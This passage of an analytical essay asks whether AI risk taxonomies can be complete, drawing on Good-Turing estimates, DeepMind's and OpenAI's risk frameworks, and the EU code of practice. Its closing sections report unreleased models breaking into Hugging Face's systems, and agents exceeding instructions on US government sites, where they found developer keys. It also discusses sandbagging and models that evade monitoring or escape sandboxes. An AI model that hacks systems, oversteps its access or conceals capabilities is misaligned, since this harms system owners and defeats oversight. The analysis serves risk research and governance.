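Three events are too few to give a success rate. They are famous partly because they surprised people, which makes the old lists look worse than they would on an ordinary sample. But anyone who already knows what happened can nearly always find a class that seems to fit, which makes the lists look better. A fairer backtest would ask people to classify a random sample of later incidents they had not heard of, using an old list. The incidents could come from existing collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository now includes two frameworks built from real incidents, one by Li and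 colleagues from 499 publicly reported incidents and one by Stanley and Lettie from 135 involving chatbots.

### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

A collection of incidents can also give a rough figure for what is missing from it. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Let N be the number of records and n₁ the number of kinds that appear exactly once. Then:

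P(the next record is of an unseen kind) ≈ n₁ / N

The reason is that a record would have been the first of its kind, had it arrived last, only if no other record is of that kind. This is true of n₁ of the N records. If a company has 200 incident records and 12 kinds appear once each, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. The company could use that figure for its "other" class.

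The estimate does not measure severity, so the unseen 6% could be trivial or include the worst incident the company will ever have. The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides incidents into kinds. If it merged all its rare kinds into broader ones, n₁ would fall to zero and the formula would put the unseen share at zero, even though the systems had not changed.

The repository's history shows that the estimate can be far too low. If each framework counts once for every class it covers, the original 43 frameworks supply 319 records by Slattery and colleagues' coding. Only one class, AI welfare, appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next record would need a new class was 1/319, or 0.3%. The next 31 frameworks supplied 288 records, of which five, or 1.7%, were for a new class, multi-agent risks, which is over five times the estimated rate.

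That comparison is rough because it rests on only five records, but there are two good reasons to expect an error in this direction. Slattery and colleagues drew the classes to fit the first 43 frameworks, and people who do this tend to avoid making a class for a single odd case, which keeps n₁ low. The subject also changed between 2024 and 2025, as developers began to connect agents to one another and researchers began to write about the results.

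The second reason is the more serious one for a taxonomy that is meant to last. The formula assumes that the next record comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose the company's 200 incidents all came from chatbots, and next year a share q of its incidents will come from agents. If a fraction u of the agents' incidents are of kinds the chatbots never produced, the chance of a new kind becomes:

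(1 − q) × n₁/N + q × u

If q is one half and u is 40%, the total is 3% + 20% = 23%, almost four times the original estimate. The 200 records help estimate only the first term, because a chatbot that only answers questions has no refunds to ignore.

The company can limit the damage by keeping separate counts for each type of system and comparing each quarter's estimate with what turns up in the next. If new kinds keep appearing faster than the formula predicts, the systems are probably changing faster than the records. A type of system that nobody has deployed yet has no records to count, so any value of u for it has to come from argument.

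## Completeness over a limited range of capability

Many people who work on AI safety make the weaker claim that a taxonomy only has to cover the next range of capability, provided that people revise it in time. They don't try to classify risks from systems that nobody has built. They replace the single domain D, which runs up to superintelligence, with a series of smaller domains and update the list of risks for each.

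Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for working this way because a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades of research, and waiting for it could mean tolerating high levels of risk in the meantime. He would rather see companies publish rough commitments early and keep improving them, much as they do with their products. He suggests that critics worry less about a framework's lack of rigour and more about how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions listed in it.

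### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues take this approach in their paper for Google DeepMind. They distinguish four areas of risk mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent.

| Area | Who has bad intent? | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user | Keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors |
| Misalignment | The AI system | Improve oversight during training, and treat the system as an untrusted insider |
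| Mistakes | Nobody | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release |
| Structural risks | No single actor is at fault | New norms and institutions |

They chose this basis because the areas need different mitigations, so knowing a risk's area helps identify how to mitigate it. They write that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights to another computer, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They expect that applying the mitigations for both areas would still help in such a case. The team of agents that missed sepsis cases is hard to place in any of the four areas, so it may be an example of a gap.

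The paper's strategy covers less than the four areas do. Shah and colleagues set aside mistakes, because they expect ordinary safety practices to make severe harm from them unlikely, and structural risks, because an AI developer has little power to fix them. They consider only systems up to "Exceptional AGI", Level 4 on the scale by Morris and colleagues, and only abilities that a model acquires through gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting its weights in small steps. This scope still includes agents, some kinds of self-improvement, and systems that have learned concepts new to people. They leave goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence to future work, although they see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at the human level.

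Shah and colleagues think they can put off those risks because they assume that general capability will not jump far ahead of gradual increases in inputs such as compute and research effort (the continuity assumption). If AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think people would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. If progress is continuous, developers can test their methods at each stage, discover which assumptions no longer hold, and plan only for the next few increases in scale.

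The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress can be in calendar time. Suppose a tenfold increase in research effort always brings the same modest gain in capability. If AI systems take over much of the research, that increase might take a month instead of a year. Shah and colleagues find this kind of acceleration plausible and accept that it would leave very little time to notice and react to new problems, so they expect AI to do more of the safety work. Progress could therefore be continuous and still be too fast for a list that people revise once a year. Anyone who relies on revision must also assume that the people revising the list can speed up.

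### Categories that companies add and drop

OpenAI has revised its list of severe risks several times. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company called this list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned its Preparedness team to look for "unknown unknowns". The team was to monitor research and actual misuse, and could argue for a new category in its monthly report. An advisory group would review the proposal and the company's leadership would decide on it, but the board could reverse the decision.

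This gave the "other" class an owner and a rule for creating new classes, which most taxonomies lack. But OpenAI's risk scorecard template had a row for "unknown unknowns", rated "low" both before and after mitigation. OpenAI marked all the ratings as illustrative. Even so, it's hard to see what evidence could justify a low rating for risks that nobody has identified.

Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't meet all five can become "research categories", which the company studies but tracks less closely. In 2026, OpenAI added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian rules.

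| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 governance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Included |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Dropped | Included, but "exploratory" |
| AI that improves itself | Part of model autonomy | Tracked separately | Part of loss of control |
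| AI that copies itself and gathers resources | Part of model autonomy | Research category | Part of loss of control |
| Sandbagging (doing worse on tests than in real use) | Not listed | Research category | Part of loss of control |

Most of these changes did not come from discovering a new risk. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons partly because nobody can fully study their development without access to classified information. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, which was death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. After dropping the category, the company still banned the use of its products for political manipulation and investigated misuse.

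Fortune (2025) reported that the 2025 changes divided safety and security experts. Google DeepMind did the opposite that September by adding harmful manipulation to its framework. OpenAI restored manipulation to its list in 2026, in a document that set a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI had not yet set any risk levels for manipulation and thought monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

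One risk was on the list, then removed, then restored within two and a half years, largely because the law and the definition of severe harm changed. Counting revisions, as Karnofsky suggests, wouldn't show whether each one made the list more complete.

Two of the 2025 criteria also make it harder to add an unfamiliar risk. The risk must be plausible, with an identifiable causal path to severe harm, and measurable, with a test for it. These are reasonable conditions for deciding what to test before a release, but a newly suspected risk will often fail both. The research categories help if someone is still looking for candidates. In August 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had a team for this. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, while OpenAI maintained that the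 team remained.

Companies also copy from one another. OpenAI modelled two of its internal reports on Anthropic's safety policy and drew on Meta's framework for the five criteria. If several companies' lists agree, that is only weak evidence that the lists are complete, because the companies did not write them independently.

### Named risks and a duty to look for others

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets some of the risk categories itself. The version by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories whose models could pose "systemic" risks to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These are the same four as in OpenAI's governance framework.

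Each signatory must also look for other risks. It starts from broad types of risk and lists the specific risks its model could pose, using research, forecasts, monitoring after release, and reports of incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. It then examines the nature and sources of these risks and decides which are systemic. For every risk it identifies, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen. These scenarios may matter more than they seem to, since the story of the email assistant in *TASRA* was a better warning than the name of the risk class it illustrated.

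A signatory must review its whole framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident or when a model develops new capabilities. The review must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Samwald and colleagues also require a record of how and why each version changed, which would let outsiders see when a company drops a category.

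The code thus sets a minimum list that a company can't shorten and gives every company a reason to extend it. Its weakness is that a regulator can easily check whether a company assessed cyber offence, but not whether it searched hard enough for a risk that nobody has named. The broad types may also steer the search, as the visible branches of the fault tree steered the students and mechanics.

### How many risks are missing at any time

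A simple model shows what "revised in time" requires. Suppose new kinds of risk arise at a rate of r per year, people take d years to notice each one, and they revise the list every t years. A newly noticed risk then waits for the next revision. It may have to wait anything from no time to the full t years, so the average wait is t/2. Each kind therefore stays off the list for d + t/2 years on average, and the average number missing at any time is:

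r(d + t/2)

By the same reasoning, if ten customers enter a shop every hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average. The values below are illustrative.

| New kinds per year (r) | Time to notice (d) | Time between revisions (t) | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 months | 1 year | 3 |
| 4 | 3 months | 16 months | 3.7 |
| 12 | 3 months | 1 year | 9 |
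| 12 | 3 months | 1 month | 3.5 |
| 12 | 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 |

The second row uses the gap between OpenAI's first two frameworks. The fourth row shows the limits of frequent revision. Even if people updated the list as soon as they noticed a risk, r × d = 3 kinds of risk would still be missing because nobody would have noticed them yet. Once revisions are monthly, a company gains more from better monitoring than from revising more often.

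Nobody knows the value of r, which depends on how finely people divide risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository added one class in 16 months, or 0.75 per year. With d at three months and t at one year, this rate gives an average of about 0.6 missing classes, which many people would find acceptable. A company that counts specific failures, such as agents ignoring refunds, would get a much higher figure.

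The rate could also rise with AI's ability to do research. A model would reach the highest self-improvement threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework if, for example, it let the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI warns that risks might then emerge faster than its oversight could identify them. If r rose fivefold, from 4 to 20, the average number of risks missing from the list would rise from 3 to 15. To bring it back to 3, people would have to notice each new risk within about four weeks and revise the list about every eight weeks.

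### When revision comes too late

The model uses a steady rate, so it doesn't show the effect of a jump in capability. If 12 new kinds of risk arise evenly over three years, about three are missing from the list at any time. If all 12 arise on the same day, all 12 are missing for the next nine months, although the three-year average is still three. People would also lose the chance to learn from the first few before facing the rest.

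The continuity assumption rules out large jumps in general capability, but not a jump in a particular risk. An act that needs several abilities at once can become much more likely to succeed while each ability improves only gradually. Developers who test the abilities separately might anticipate this, but those who test only for the complete act would have much less warning.

A general safeguard may still stop a risk that is missing from the list. Developers often use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses, a strategy known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection depends on whether the layers fail together. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance that all ten fail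 is still 10%, the same as for a single safeguard.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI, including training on human feedback and having two systems debate in front of a human judge, against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable differences. One condition is extreme or sudden growth in capability, since a technique may stop working above a certain level.

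Even a rare shared failure matters. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time, independently, under ordinary conditions, but a jump that defeats all three has a 1% chance of occurring. The overall chance of failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³, or about 1.1%. Adding seven more layers of the same kind lowers it only to about 1.0%. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each technique is less reliable. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring and other controls that limit the damage from a misaligned system. Those controls may be the layers most likely to catch an unlisted risk.

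A system that hides what it can do causes a different problem, because it lengthens the time to notice. Suppose that one of four new kinds of risk each year involves an ability that systems conceal for three years, while people notice the other three within three months. With yearly revisions, the average number missing is:

3 × (0.25 + 0.5) + 1 × (3 + 0.5) = 5.75

The concealed kind accounts for 3.5 of the total, more than the other three kinds combined. The list may already include "sandbagging", as OpenAI's has since 2025, but that entry doesn't identify which ability a system is hiding.

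Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The company has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. Such caution works only for defined thresholds, since a company can't assume the worst about an ability it hasn't thought of. The loss-of-control category in OpenAI's governance framework extends to systems so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect whether they are evading human control. For such a system, d has no known upper limit, and revising the list more often would not help.

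The last difficulty is that some harms are so severe that people have to decide how to prevent them before seeing one happen. Shah and colleagues limited their paper to severe harms for this reason. Suppose each unlisted kind of risk has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a permanent catastrophe. If the taxonomy is always missing three kinds, the chance is about 0.3% per year, or 3% over a decade, even if every scheduled revision happens on time. For these harms, "noticing" has to mean noticing a near miss, a worrying test result or a good argument. Shah and colleagues accept that this means preparing for some risks without clear evidence that the necessary capabilities exist.

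### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

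The 2025 framework already covered this danger. It warned that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk. The gap was in where OpenAI applied its safeguards. Most of those in the framework were conditions for releasing a model, and although OpenAI monitored some of its training, it did not monitor every training run in which models used tools. A complete list of risks would not have closed this gap, just as naming operator error did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

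Within weeks, OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet more strictly and extended monitoring to all tool-using training and testing of its more capable models. Staff were to pause any activity that set off an alarm unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Costs like this matter because developers' unwillingness or inability to pay for safety is one of Dung and Mai's shared conditions for failure.

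OpenAI was slower to update the framework than it had expected. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical but still linked to the 2025 framework.

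OpenAI paused again in late September, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The testing organisation Transluce also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. Some of these summer incidents may have happened before the August rules took effect, so they don't show that the rules failed.

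These events support the weaker claim in one respect, because the harms were small enough for the company to study them and change its rules, as advocates of continuous progress would hope. One company's disclosure can also help others notice a risk sooner. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios. In September OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set up a process for publishing unexpected behaviour, starting with six reports from the previous six months. But in each case the rules changed after a model had acted, and the first sign of the next risk may not be as mild.

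The September pause ended on October 1. The rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, keep the most advanced training off the live internet. They also require a safety review before a research model goes to staff for use and another before its release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Like the five-second pause in the flash crash, such an order works even if nobody knows the class of risk. Someone still has to notice a problem and give the order. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.
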